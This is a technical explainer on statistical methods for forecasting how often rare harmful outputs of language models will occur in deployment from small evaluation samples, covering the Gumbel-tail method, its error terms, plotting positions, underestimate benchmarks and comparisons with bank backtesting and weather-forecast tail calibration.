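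All of this assumes that the forecaster has chosen the right family of distributions, since a calibrating prior widens the forecast only within that family. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis*, repeat a warning from the statistical literature that published uncertainties for extreme levels are best read as lower bounds, because they leave out the chance that the model is wrong. In December 1999, rain in the Venezuelan state of Vargas caused landslides that killed an estimated 30,000 people. According to Belzile and Davison, an earlier fit to yearly maxima up to 1998 had implied that such rain would occur about once in 18 million years, while more sophisticated models gave much more reasonable figures.

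### An unbiased level or a reliable probability?

In the exponential example, the corrected level is 44% above the true Q(1,000) on average and falls below it in only 16% of samples. Whether this overestimation is a fault depends on what the forecast is for.

Jewson and colleagues accept such a bias partly because nobody knows the true level outside a simulation. A forecaster can count how often new values exceed a forecast level, but can't check whether the level itself is biased. Bias is also an average over imaginary repetitions of one situation with fixed parameters, while a forecaster makes single forecasts for many different rivers or cities. Reliable probabilities can be added up across them.

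Bias also depends on the scale of measurement. A forecast that is unbiased for a language model's elicitation score ψ will generally be biased for the elicitation probability p. But the chance of exceeding the forecast is the same on both scales, because a query that exceeds it on one also exceeds it on the other.

The case for an unbiased level is that people often need the level itself. Every extra metre of sea wall costs more, so a forecast that is routinely too high wastes money. Belzile and Davison take a similar view when they compare estimators by the average error of the forecast level.

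On a heavy tail, removing bias from the estimated level can conflict badly with achieving the stated exceedance rate. Take a Pareto distribution with S(x) = x^(−2) above a minimum of 1, so that γ = 0.5 and Q(1,000) is 31.6. A forecaster who knows the minimum estimates the exponent from ten values. The plug-in level averages 69, more than twice the true level, because a few samples give enormous forecasts. Yet it is too low in 54% of samples, and new values exceed it about five times as often as the stated 1 in 1,000. Lowering the forecasts to remove the upward bias would produce still more exceedances. The calibrated level has exactly the right exceedance rate, but half of the calibrated forecasts are above 123, nearly four times the true level.

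Reliability is also an average, so it is most useful to someone who can spread the errors over many separate estimates. The government with 1,000 flood defences can do this only if each design uses its own data. Gerrard and Tsanakas note that insurers who pool their loss records reduce each firm's chance of failure but make it more likely that several fail together. A developer who evaluates one model once has a single estimate, and any underestimate affects the whole deployment.

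Calibrated levels are a poor basis for comparing risks when the amounts of data differ. Suppose two models have exponential scores with the same sample mean, one from ten queries and the other from 100. Their plug-in one-in-1,000 levels are both 6.91 times that mean. The calibrated levels are 9.95 and 7.15 times the mean, so the first model looks 39% worse only because its developer tested it on fewer queries. The smaller sample justifies a larger margin for the first model, but it isn't evidence that the model is more dangerous.

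## When does a straight line through the highest scores overshoot?

The Gumbel-tail method, which Jones and colleagues use for language models, assumes an exponential tail and extends a straight line through the highest scores. When the line is fitted to the ten highest scores, its forecasts are too high on average even if the tail is exactly exponential. In that case, fitting an exponential distribution by maximum likelihood gives a forecast level that is right on average, although new values exceed it too often. The line overshoots more if the tail is lighter than exponential. A heavier tail or a rare kind of query that the evaluation missed reduces the overshoot, and either can make the forecasts too low.

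### From ten scores to a forecast

The method has six steps:

1. Compute the elicitation score ψ = −log(−log p) of each of the m evaluation queries.
2. Keep the k highest scores. Jones and colleagues use k = 10.
3. Give the i-th highest score a plotting position, which is an estimate of the share of all queries that score higher. With the position i/(m + 1) and 1,000 queries, the highest score gets 1/1,001 and the tenth highest gets 10/1,001.
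4. Fit the line log S = aψ + b by ordinary least squares, with the logs of the plotting positions as the outcome and the scores as the predictor. The slope a is negative.
5. Set S = 1/n and solve for the score, which gives Q = −(log n + b)/a.
6. Convert the score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

Suppose 1,000 evaluation queries give a line with a = −5 and b = −17. At S = 1/1,000, the line gives a score of −2.02, or a probability of 0.05%. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so Q is −1.10 and the forecast probability is 5.0%. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by 0.63, so it falls from 7.5 at n = 1,000 to 4.7 at n = 10,000 and 3.0 at n = 100,000. Jones and colleagues describe the growth of risk as a power law because of this constant factor.

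In their paper, the formula in step 5 appears as −(log n − b)/a. The minus sign before b is an error, because the preceding line of their derivation, log(1/n) = aQ + b, gives the version above. In the example, the printed formula would give a probability of 99.7%.

The paper does not state which plotting position it uses. Schwarzer and Niekum inferred i/(m + 1) from the points and fitted line in one of its figures.

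### Why an exponential tail is a straight line

Suppose that scores above some point have an exponential tail, S(x) = e^(−(x − μ)/σ). Taking logs gives

log S(x) = μ/σ − x/σ

This is a straight line with a = −1/σ and b = μ/σ. Solving it at S = 1/n gives Q(n) = μ + σ log n.

A Gumbel distribution has an almost exponential tail. Its survival function is 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x − μ)/σ), and for small ε this is close to ε. At the one-in-100 level, the two differ by about half a percent.

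Jones and colleagues explain by analogy why elicitation scores might behave this way. When developers train a language model with more computing power, the log of its average loss falls roughly linearly with the log of the computing power. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimization, so the riskiest query's score might rise linearly with log n. They present this as intuition and also argue more generally that the log survival function should be nearly straight whenever the maxima of large samples tend to a Gumbel distribution.

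That more general condition is too weak for a long extrapolation, because normal and lognormal scores meet it even though their tails bend. A forecaster needs the log survival function to stay straight from the tenth-highest evaluation score to the one-in-n level.

### Three terms in the error

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of the method into three terms and a remainder:

forecast − deployment maximum = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

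| Term | Source | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Chance variation in the highest scores, and the way the forecaster fits and reads the line | Too high on average at k = 10 |
| Curvature | Bending of the tail | Too high if the tail is lighter than exponential, too low if it is heavier |
| Occupancy | A rare, high-scoring kind of query that is present in deployment but absent from the evaluation | Too low |

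They measure each term in units of the tail's local slope, which is the rise in the one-in-n level when n grows from m to e × m (about 2.72m). For an exponential tail, this slope is σ.

In these units, the distribution of the rank term depends only on k, the deployment ratio and the plotting positions, so it is the same for every model and every continuous distribution of scores. The rank term is the error that would remain if the tail were perfectly straight. Schwarzer and Niekum checked its predicted mean by running the method on a million simulated evaluations with exponential scores, and the averages agreed to within about 0.005.

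### Four effects in the rank term

Their main example comes from an experiment in which a language model has to guard a password against prompts designed to extract it. The evaluation has m = 44 prompts, the deployment has n = 891, and the line runs through the ten highest scores. At these sizes, the rank term averages +1.00, which is the sum of four effects.

| Effect | Cause | Size |
|---|---|---|
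| Level | The plotting positions make the scores look too common | +0.15 |
| Spacing | The positions of the top scores are too close together | +0.93 |
| Direction of regression | The forecaster regresses positions on scores, then solves for the score | +0.50 |
| Read-off depth | The forecaster reads the line at 1/n, but the deployment maximum averages more than Q(n) | −0.58 |

The first two effects come from taking a logarithm. Let the depth of a score be −log S, so that rarer scores are deeper. The survival value of the i-th highest score varies from one evaluation to another, and it averages exactly i/(m + 1). But the line uses depths, and the average of −log S is greater than −log of the average. The mean depth of the i-th highest score is

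1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/m

The mean depth of the highest of 44 scores is 4.37, while the plotting position 1/45 gives 3.81. For the tenth highest, the mean depth is 1.54 and the plotting position gives 1.50.

All ten points are therefore too shallow, by 0.15 on average. This shifts the line and raises the forecast by the same amount, which is the level effect. The error is also much larger for the top score than for the tenth. The positions span 2.30 units of depth, while the mean depths span 2.83, so the line through the scores is 21% too steep on average. The forecast extends this line from the centre of the ten points, at a depth of 2.30, to log 891, at 6.79. Over those 4.5 units, the extra 21% adds 0.93 to the forecast.

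The read-off effect works in the opposite direction. Setting S = 1/n makes the forecast an estimate of Q(n), but on an exponential tail the deployment maximum is on average about 0.58σ higher than Q(n) (0.577… is Euler's constant). The average forecast is therefore 1.58σ too high when measured against Q(n) instead of the maximum.

With an average error of +1.00, the forecast matches the average maximum of about 2,400 prompts instead of 891. In the earlier example with a = −5, one unit of local slope is 0.2 in ψ, so the same error would raise a probability from 5.0% to 8.6%.

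Individual forecasts vary much more than this. The mean square of the rank term is 10.4, so its typical size is about 3.2 units, three times its average. Many forecasts are too low even when the tail is exactly exponential.

When Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between two models for generating attacks, they noticed that the forecasts also tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. The rank term could have contributed to this, since it also grows with the deployment ratio, but so could curvature.

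### Which plotting position?

Engineers have argued about plotting positions for decades. Mackay, Richards and Jonathan (2026), in *Diagnostic Tools for Extreme Value Regression Models*, note that the best choice depends on the kind of plot. For three of the 44 scores in the password example, the table compares the positions given by four common formulas with the scores' mean depths.

| Position of the i-th highest score | Depth of highest | Depth of second | Depth of tenth |
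|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical, i/m | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.48 |
| Weibull, i/(m + 1) | 3.81 | 3.11 | 1.50 |
| Gringorten, (i − 0.44)/(m + 0.12) | 4.37 | 3.34 | 1.53 |
| Hazen, (i − 0.5)/m | 4.48 | 3.38 | 1.53 |
| Mean depth | 4.37 | 3.37 | 1.54 |

Gringorten derived his formula for plotting data from a Gumbel distribution. It almost matches the mean depths, so it removes nearly all of the level and spacing effects. The direction and read-off effects remain and partly cancel each other, leaving an average error of −0.18 in the password example.

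Erto and Lepore (2014), in *Plotting positions close to the exact unbiased solution*, describe the dispute over the Weibull position. The engineer Lasse Makkonen argued that i/(m + 1) is the only correct choice for every distribution and application, because it gives the exact probability that the next observation will exceed the i-th highest in the sample. Several other researchers, including Erto and Lepore, rejected this conclusion.

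Makkonen's premise is true, and it gives the correct chance that the next query will beat the current record, 1/(m + 1). Fitting a straight line, however, requires positions at which the average scores lie on that line, and for an exponential tail those are the mean depths.

Erto and Lepore compared 13 sets of positions on 10,000 simulated samples each of 5, 10 and 30 values, from Gumbel and normal distributions. The Weibull position had the highest average of three error measures for every sample size and both distributions. For 30 Gumbel values its average error was 0.088, against 0.045 for Gringorten's position and 0.039 for a new one they proposed. Their measures cover the whole distribution and their lines use every value in the sample, so these ratios may not hold for a forecast from the ten highest scores.

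### Why the direction of regression matters

Erto and Lepore regress the scores on the positions, while Jones and colleagues regress the positions on the scores and then solve for the score. Both lines pass through the centre of the points, but they have different slopes. Write x for the scores and u for the depths given by the plotting positions. The rise in score for each unit of depth is

Cov(x, u)/Var(u) when the forecaster regresses scores on positions

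Var(x)/Cov(x, u) when the forecaster regresses positions on scores and solves for the score

The second slope divided by the first is 1/r², where r is the correlation between x and u. Since r² is at most 1, the second slope is at least as large as the first. The forecast always lies deeper than the centre of the points, so the method of Jones and colleagues gives the higher forecast unless the points lie exactly on a line. If r² is 0.9, their line rises 11% more between the centre and the forecast.

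Ordinary least squares treats the predictor as exact and the outcome as noisy. Here the positions are fixed and the scores vary between evaluations, so using the scores as the predictor reverses these roles. The noise in the scores flattens the fitted line of log survival against score. When the forecaster solves this flatter line for the score, each unit of depth corresponds to a larger change in score.

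### Removing the mean error

Schwarzer and Niekum derived two exact corrections for the method of Jones and colleagues. The first keeps the Weibull positions but reads the line at a less extreme level. In the password example, that level is about 2.1/n, or one in 420 instead of one in 891. The second places each score at its mean depth, then increases each depth's distance from their average, by 8.7% at k = 10. The forecaster reads this line at the mean depth of the deployment maximum, which is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

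Regressing scores on positions allows a simpler correction, which statisticians have known since the 1950s. The forecaster plots each score at its mean depth and reads the fitted line at the mean depth of the deployment maximum. The mean error is then zero for every k and n, because the average scores lie exactly on the true line and the fitted value is a weighted sum of the scores.

No fixed set of positions can do the same for the method of Jones and colleagues, so the corrections have to change with k. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that the requirements for k = 2, where the two directions of regression give the same line, conflict with those for k = 3, where the lines differ.

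A forecaster can also avoid using plotting positions. For exponentially distributed scores, the unbiased forecast with the least variance is the k-th highest score plus a multiple of the average amount by which the higher scores exceed it. The table compares these options in the password example.

| Forecast | Mean error | Mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull positions, positions on scores, read at 1/n | +1.00 | 10.4 |
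| Same line, read at about 2.1/n | 0 | 7.3 |
| Mean depths, positions on scores, read at the mean depth of the maximum | +0.43 | 8.1 |
| Same, with the depths spread apart by 8.7% | 0 | 7.1 |
| Mean depths, scores on positions, read at the mean depth of the maximum | 0 | 6.9 |
| Least-variance unbiased forecast, without a line | 0 | 5.5 |

Most of the mean square error remains after every correction. The randomness of the deployment maximum alone accounts for 1.6. Any forecast from the ten highest scores that shifts and rescales with them has a mean square error of at least 5.1.

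These figures are theoretical, because Schwarzer and Niekum worked out the corrections after running their experiments, which used the Weibull positions throughout. The corrections also address only the rank error. On a heavy tail, this upward error partly offsets the downward error from curvature, so removing it makes the forecast worse on average.

### When the tail bends

The effect of curvature is easiest to see without sampling error. Suppose a forecaster knows the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 levels exactly, draws a straight line through them on a plot of score against log n, and extends it to one in 100,000. The extension covers two more factors of ten, so the forecast is Q(1,000) plus twice the step from Q(100) to Q(1,000).

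| Scores | Q(100) | Q(1,000) | Forecast of Q(100,000) | True Q(100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.33 | 3.09 | 4.62 | 4.26 |
| Exponential | 4.61 | 6.91 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 10 | 31.6 | 75 | 316 |

For the normal distribution, about one case in 500,000 exceeds the forecast. For the Pareto distribution, one in 5,600 does, so a deployment of 100,000 cases would contain about 18 that exceed it.

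The forecast is 1.2 too high on the normal tail and 15 too low on the Pareto tail, in units of the local slope at one in 1,000. With ten scores, the mean rank error at the same deployment ratio is about 1.5, which would roughly double the overshoot on the normal tail but barely change the shortfall on the Pareto tail.

The hazard rate, the density divided by the survival function, predicts the sign of the curvature term. It measures how quickly the remaining cases thin out as the score rises. It is constant for exponential scores. For normal scores it rises, so high scores become rare faster than the line implies and the forecast is too high. For the Pareto distribution in the table it is 2/x, which falls as x grows, so the forecast is too low.

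Curvature also depends on the scale of measurement. Since the logarithm of a Pareto variable is exponentially distributed, a forecaster who took logs of the Pareto scores before drawing the line would forecast exactly 316. The elicitation score ψ is meant to straighten the tail of elicitation probabilities in the same way, but it may do so for one model or behaviour and not another.

### When a rare kind of query is missing, or present by luck

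When the evaluation contains no queries of a rare, high-scoring kind, the occupancy term is the amount by which the highest score among those rare queries in deployment exceeds the highest score among common ones, or zero if it does not.

A forecast from an evaluation that does contain one of these queries can overshoot badly. In the earlier mixture, 99.9% of scores are exponential and the other 0.1% come from the same distribution shifted up by 10. With m = 100 and n = 10,000, the true Q(n) is 12.3. Setting each of the ten highest scores to its average value gives a typical line. The method then forecasts 10.7 if all ten are common scores, but about 28 if the highest is a rare score, because that single point makes the line far too steep.

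The first case is more likely, since about nine in ten such evaluations contain no rare score. The direction of the error depends partly on chance. Schwarzer and Niekum note that the forecast can vary widely when an evaluation contains about one rare query on average. Once an evaluation contains enough rare queries to fill the top ten scores, the line describes their tail and the occupancy problem disappears.

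### Where the decomposition holds

Schwarzer and Niekum derived the decomposition for a fixed k as the evaluation grows. They assume that evaluation and deployment scores are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so no two scores tie. Estimating elicitation probabilities by counting outputs violates this assumption, because 100 outputs per query allow only 101 different values. Their proof also requires the curve of Q(n) against log n to be smooth, apart from any rare kind of query, which they treat separately.

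The most restrictive condition is that relative curvature, the proportional change in the local slope per unit of depth, must approach zero as m grows. Otherwise the remainder will not become small compared with the rank term. Relative curvature is always zero for exponential scores. For standard lognormal scores it approaches zero slowly, falling from 0.21 at m = 1,000 to 0.16 at m = 1,000,000. For Pareto scores with exponent 2 it is 0.5 at every depth. On Pareto tails and on tails with an upper limit, the remainder is about as large as the rank term however many cases the forecaster evaluates. In these cases the signs of the three terms are still a useful guide, but their sum does not estimate the error accurately.

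Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the decomposition on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. With m = 5,000, n = 50,000 and k = 10, the rank term should average +0.79 for any score. The table gives the average errors they found for five scores, in units of the local slope.

| Score | Average error |
|---|---|
| Toxicity, as rated by a classifier | +2.46 |
| Length of the reply | +1.85 |
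| Average improbability of the reply's tokens under a small language model | +0.83 |
| Log-probability that the small model's reply begins with an offensive word | +0.35 |
| Total improbability of the reply's tokens | −0.66 |

The forecasts were too high on average for four of the five scores. For toxicity, reply length and offensive first words, the remainder was between +2.4 and +7.8, much larger than the rank term. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that these scores approach an upper limit at depths the evaluation does not reach, so the scores level off while the line keeps rising. The rank and curvature terms do not capture this levelling off because they depend only on the shape of the tail near the one-in-m level. The occupancy term cannot explain the overshoot either, because it can only lower the forecast. Uniformly distributed scores, which have an upper limit, gave a remainder of +5.65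 at the same sizes.

Further checks did not confirm this explanation. When Schwarzer and Niekum varied m from 1,000 to 25,000 at the same deployment ratio, the errors for toxicity, length and offensive first words showed no clear pattern. The division between curvature and remainder was also unstable. For reply length, the estimated curvature term ranged from −4.71 to +2.48 depending on how much of the tail they used, while the average total error stayed near +1.85.

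## What should the fraction of underestimates be?

The fraction of underestimates depends only on whether each forecast fell below its deployment maximum. It is the same whether the forecasts are expressed as elicitation scores or elicitation probabilities, so a tester can pool forecasts for different behaviours and models. The average error, by contrast, depends on the scale of measurement, and a few large misses can dominate it.

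Jones and colleagues single out underestimates because they can give developers a false sense of security. A developer who expects the riskiest query to succeed once in 10,000 attempts may leave out safeguards that a success rate of 5% would have justified. Jones and colleagues expect an unbiased method to underestimate 50% of the time, which is correct if the method estimates the median of the deployment maximum. The Gumbel-tail method instead estimates Q(n), and a forecaster who knew Q(n) exactly would underestimate 63% of the time.

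### The score of a forecaster who knows the distribution

Each of the n deployment cases has a chance of 1/n of exceeding Q(n). The chance that none of them does is (1 − 1/n)^n, so

P(deployment maximum > Q(n)) = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n

Q(n) should underestimate the largest of n cases 65% of the time for n = 10 and 63.2% of the time for n = 10,000, whatever the shape of the distribution. The fraction approaches 1 − 1/e as n grows. On average, one case per deployment exceeds Q(n), but about 37% of deployments have none, 37% have one and 26% have two or more.

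If a forecaster aims at some other level Q(h), the fraction of underestimates is close to 1 − e^(−n/h). This equals 50% when h = n/log 2, or about 1.44n. So to be too low half the time in deployments of 100,000 queries, a forecaster has to forecast the one-in-144,000 level.

A third natural target is the mean of the maximum. On an exponential tail, this mean is 0.58σ above Q(n), which equals Q(1.78n), and the fraction of underestimates is 43%.

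| Forecast | Equivalent level | Fraction of underestimates |
|---|---|---|
| One-in-n level | Q(n) | 63% |
| Median of the maximum | Q(1.44n) | 50% |
| Mean of the maximum, exponential tail | Q(1.78n) | 43% |
| Mean of the maximum, Pareto tail with exponent 2 | Q(3.14n) | 27% |
| Level that 5% of maxima exceed | Q(19.5n) | 5% |

These benchmarks follow from the definitions, assuming a forecaster with no estimation error. They are not in the paper by Jones and colleagues. As the last row shows, 50% is not the only reasonable goal, since a developer who considers underestimating worse than overestimating may want far fewer underestimates.

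The benchmark for the mean varies because a few enormous maxima can pull the mean far above the median, as with the Pareto tail. It also depends on the scale, because converting the mean of the highest ψ to a probability does not give the mean of the highest p.

This affects the comparison that Jones and colleagues make between the Gumbel-tail method and a simpler baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the elicitation scores and forecasts the expected maximum of n draws from it. If the scores were normal and the forecaster knew their distribution, the baseline forecast would be too low in about 44% of deployments of size 10,000. Its benchmark is therefore 44%, compared with 63% for the Gumbel-tail method. Jones and colleagues report underestimates 34% of the time for the Gumbel-tail method and 72% for the baseline. The baseline is further from 50%, but the two methods are about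 equally far from their own benchmarks, with the Gumbel-tail method 29 points below and the baseline 28 points above.

### What a score below 50% implies

Forecasters have to estimate Q(n), and their errors change the expected fraction of underestimates. If the tail is exponential and the estimates are normally distributed around the true Q(n) with a standard deviation of three local slopes, the fraction is 57% instead of 63%. As the errors get larger, the scatter of the maximum matters less and the fraction approaches 50%. On an exponential tail, it can't fall below 50% as long as the estimates are distributed symmetrically around Q(n).

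A method that aims at Q(n) but scores well below 50% on such a tail must therefore have asymmetric errors. Most likely, it usually forecasts too high. Even on an exactly exponential tail, the Gumbel-tail method's forecasts are too high on average, by 1.58 local slopes in the password example. But a method can score well below 50% without most of its forecasts being above Q(n). If half of them were just below Q(n) and the other half were enormous, the fraction of underestimates would be 32%.

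A low score does not always indicate a fault either. The earlier exponential example, with ten measured values and a deployment of 1,000 cases, shows why.

| Forecast | Average number of deployment cases above it | Fraction of underestimates |
|---|---|---|
| True Q(1,000) | 1.0 | 63% |
| Plug-in level, 6.91 times the sample mean | 5.2 | 61% |
| Calibrated level, 9.95 times the sample mean | 1.0 | 24% |

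The plug-in forecast scores almost the same as the true level, although cases exceed the forecast five times as often. Cases exceed the calibrated level at exactly the right rate, but it scores 39 points below the benchmark.

The two columns measure different probabilities. Jewson and colleagues use "predictive coverage probability" for the chance that a single new value exceeds the forecast level, averaged over many samples. The fraction of underestimates is the chance that at least one of n new values exceeds it. If a forecast is so low that 50 deployment cases exceed it, all 50 count toward the coverage probability, but the forecast counts as only one underestimate. The plug-in method's excess comes mostly from a minority of very low forecasts, which barely affect the fraction of underestimates.

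### Good scores for bad forecasts

The fraction of underestimates also doesn't measure the size of the errors. If the riskiest query turns out to have an elicitation probability of 5%, forecasts of 4.9% and one in a billion both count as underestimates. A method that is slightly low in 70% of cases could be much more useful than one that is far too low in 40%. The absolute log error, the other common measure for these forecasts, takes size into account.

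A forecaster can also control the score without looking at any data. Someone who always forecasts a probability of 1 will never underestimate. Someone who tosses a coin and forecasts 1 for heads and 0 for tails will score 50%, and a weighted coin can produce 63% or any other benchmark.

Biased forecasts can still have the right overall fraction of underestimates if opposite biases cancel. Suppose a method underestimates 80% of the time for one behaviour and 20% of the time for another. With equal numbers of forecasts for each, the overall fraction is 50%.

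Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, discuss a standard example of this, the "unfocused forecaster". The outcome has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The forecast is an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy shifted up or down by 1 at random. The outcome exceeds the forecast's median 31% of the time when the shift is up and 69% of the time when it is down. The average is exactly 50%, and the biases cancel in the same way at every other percentile.

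The unfocused forecaster's upward and downward shifts do not cancel at a fixed extreme threshold, because an upward shift adds far more probability beyond the threshold than a downward shift removes. The true chance of an outcome more than three standard deviations above the mean is 0.13%, while the forecaster's stated chance averages 0.64%.

Allen and colleagues recommend sorting the forecasts into groups and checking each group separately. For language models, the groups could be behaviours, models or deployment ratios. If 80% of the forecasts in one group are underestimates and 20% in another, those two fractions are much more informative than the overall 50%, provided each group contains enough forecasts.

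### How many forecasts are enough?

If N forecasts are independent and the true fraction is f, the standard error of the measured fraction is

√(f(1 − f)/N)

With 100 forecasts and a fraction of underestimates near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. With ten forecasts, the standard error is 16 points. A tester needs about 110 independent forecasts for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true fraction of 63% from one of 50% at the usual 5% significance level.

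Forecasts are often not independent. Two forecasts for the same deployment are compared with the same maximum, so one unusually risky query can make both too low. Forecasts for different deployments may also share a behaviour or a model, and if its tail curves in a way the method handles badly, they will tend to err in the same direction.

Suppose the forecasts come in groups of size c, and any two in the same group have a correlation of ρ between their results (too low or not). Then N forecasts carry about as much information as

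N/(1 + (c − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 1,000 forecasts in 20 groups of 50, a correlation of 0.2 reduces the effective number to 93. The standard error is then about 5 points instead of 1.6.

Jones and colleagues' design has several such overlaps. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 target outputs and divided each pool into as many non-overlapping sets of m + n queries as possible. With m = 1,000, a full pool yields nine sets when n is 10,000, but only one when n is 50,000 or more. They repeated this for three evaluation sizes, nine deployment sizes and four models, giving about 5,200 forecasts if every pool is full.

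If all of these were independent, the standard error would be 0.7 points. But the sets are disjoint only within each combination of m and n. Different combinations reuse the same queries, and a single query can be the deployment maximum at several deployment sizes. If all the forecasts for a target were too high or too low together, there would be only 19 independent results, and the standard error would be about 11 points. The real standard error must be between these two values. A tester can estimate it by computing the fraction separately for each target and measuring how much the fraction varies across targets.

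### Counting exceedances in banking

Banks have counted underestimates for decades. A bank's value-at-risk is the loss it expects to exceed on only a stated share of days, usually 1%. Each day with a larger loss counts as an exceedance, and too many exceedances suggest that the bank's model understates its risk.

The standard test comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, gives the formula. If I of T days are exceedances, the observed rate is q = I/T and the stated rate is α, the statistic is

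2 log{[(1 − q)/(1 − α)]^(T − I) × (q/α)^I}

The statistic is zero when q equals α and grows as q moves away from α. If the model is accurate and the days are independent, the statistic exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of large samples.

The same test works for the fraction of underestimates, with α set to the benchmark. If 50 of 100 independent forecasts are too low, the statistic is zero against a benchmark of 50% and 7.2 against a benchmark of 63%. The second value is strong evidence that the forecasts differ from a perfect forecast of Q(n). A tester who picks the wrong benchmark can declare a method unbiased when it is biased, or the reverse.

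Exceedance tests of rare levels have little power. With one year of daily data, a common cut-off for rejecting a 1% value-at-risk is eight exceedances. Campbell cites Kupiec's finding that if losses actually exceed a bank's reported 1% value-at-risk on 3% of days, this cut-off has only a 65% chance of detecting the error. With two years of data, the chance rises to about 90%.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, faces the same problem. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates for 250 independent days:

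| Cut-off for rejecting the model | Accurate models rejected | Models with a true rate of 3% accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceedances | 10.8% | 12.8% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 or more | 0.0% | 77.9% |

No single cut-off keeps both errors low, so the Basel Committee uses three zones. Under its *Internal models approach*, in the version that took effect in 2023, up to four exceedances in 250 days have no consequences. Five to nine raise the bank's capital requirement, and at ten or more the supervisor raises it further or may forbid the bank to use the model. A day for which the bank cannot produce a figure counts as an exceedance, so banks gain nothing by leaving out difficult days.

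These rules do not penalize a bank for having too few exceedances. A bank could avoid exceedances by reporting an enormous value-at-risk, much as a forecaster can avoid underestimates by always predicting a probability of 1. But under the rules Campbell described in 2005, a bank that reported a higher value-at-risk had to hold more capital, so exaggeration was expensive. A developer who tests forecasts of language-model behaviour has no such check on exaggeration unless the comparison also penalizes overestimates.

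Campbell also argues that the timing of exceedances matters, not just their number. Four in a row may be a worse sign than eight spread evenly over time, because they suggest that the model responds too slowly when markets become more dangerous. But a rule that only counts exceedances would raise the capital requirement for the eight and not for the four. One test of timing compares how often exceedances occur on days after an exceedance with how often they occur on other days. For language models, the corresponding check is whether underestimates cluster in particular behaviours or models.

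### Checking the whole tail

The fraction of underestimates uses only one point of each forecast, but the Gumbel-tail method produces a whole line. If the line gives a survival value S(x) for score x, the forecast chance that all n deployment scores stay at or below x is (1 − S(x))^n. A tester can set x to the actual maximum to find its percentile in the forecast distribution.

The earlier line with a = −5 and b = −17 gave a forecast of 5.0% for the riskiest of 100,000 queries. If that query's actual elicitation probability is 13%, it is at the 86th percentile of the forecast distribution, and if it is 26%, it is at the 98th. Both outcomes make the forecast an underestimate, but the second is much stronger evidence against the line. Over many forecasts, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. The fraction of underestimates shows only whether 63% of those percentiles are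 above the 37th.

Statisticians call a forecast distribution calibrated if outcomes fall evenly across its percentiles. Allen and colleagues show that a calibrated forecast can still be wrong about extremes, so they define tail calibration separately, with two conditions for outcomes above a high threshold.

One condition is that the number of outcomes above the threshold, divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it, should be close to 1. Suppose 50 forecasts each give a 2% chance that some query in the deployment will have an elicitation probability above one half. The expected number of such deployments is one. If there are four, the ratio is 4 and the forecasts understate the danger.

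The other condition, severity, is that outcomes that pass the threshold should exceed it by as much as the forecasts imply. Allen and colleagues give an example of forecasts that badly fail this condition even though they get occurrence exactly right. Each outcome has an exponential distribution with its own random scale, and the forecaster uses another scale drawn independently in the same way. The average forecast probability is correct at every threshold. But extreme outcomes arise mostly when the true scale is large, and the forecaster's scale is then usually smaller, so the forecasts greatly understate how extreme those outcomes will be.

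They also tested forecasts of daily rain and snow at 112 stations in central Europe, using 81,548 pairs of forecasts and observations. Correcting a weather model's output with a logistic distribution gave forecasts that looked well calibrated overall, but their tails were too light. About 1% of past measurements exceeded 10 mm and about 0.5% exceeded 15 mm. At both thresholds, these forecasts failed a binomial test of occurrence and a test of severity. A correction based on the generalized extreme value distribution did much better in the tail, though it did not pass every test. The logistic version scored about 1% better on a standard measure of overall accuracy, so a forecaster who relied on that measure would have chosen the version with the worse tail.

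Training a model to forecast extremes better can make its other forecasts worse. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) compared a simple statistical model with two kinds of neural network on three-day forecasts of wind speed at 124 weather stations. None of the models, including the more flexible neural networks, was calibrated for winds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5%.

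Wessel and colleagues then changed the training objective. For the simple model, adding a penalty for tail miscalibration reduced that miscalibration by 65%, but raised overall miscalibration by 187% and lowered overall accuracy by 4.8%. When they instead gave extra weight to accuracy at high wind speeds, tail miscalibration fell by 45% and overall miscalibration rose by 14%, with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

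## What does the absolute log error measure, and what does it hide?

Jones and colleagues measure the size of each forecast's error with the absolute log error,

|log₁₀(forecast) − log₁₀(outcome)|

where the outcome is the highest elicitation probability in the deployment. If the forecast is 0.0001 and the outcome is 0.01, the two logs are −4 and −2, so the error is 2. An error of 1 means a factor of ten in either direction, and an error of 0.3 means a factor of two. The plain absolute error of the same forecast, without logs, is 0.0099.

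### Small probabilities and large ones

Jones and colleagues report both errors because the log error shows differences between small probabilities and the plain error shows differences between large ones.

| Forecast | Outcome | Log error | Plain error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | 3 | 0.000001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

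In the first row, an attacker who repeats the riskiest query a million times should expect one success, while the forecast implies 0.001 successes. The plain error is too small to notice. In the third row, the query fails one time in 20 instead of half the time, but the log error looks minor. Neither error is large in the last row, which seems right for most purposes because both probabilities describe a query that nearly always works.

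The plain error is also larger for an overestimate than for an underestimate by the same factor. If the outcome is 0.01, a forecast ten times too low has a plain error of 0.009, and one ten times too high has a plain error of 0.09. An underestimate's plain error can never be larger than the outcome itself, so always forecasting zero will look accurate on any rare behaviour.

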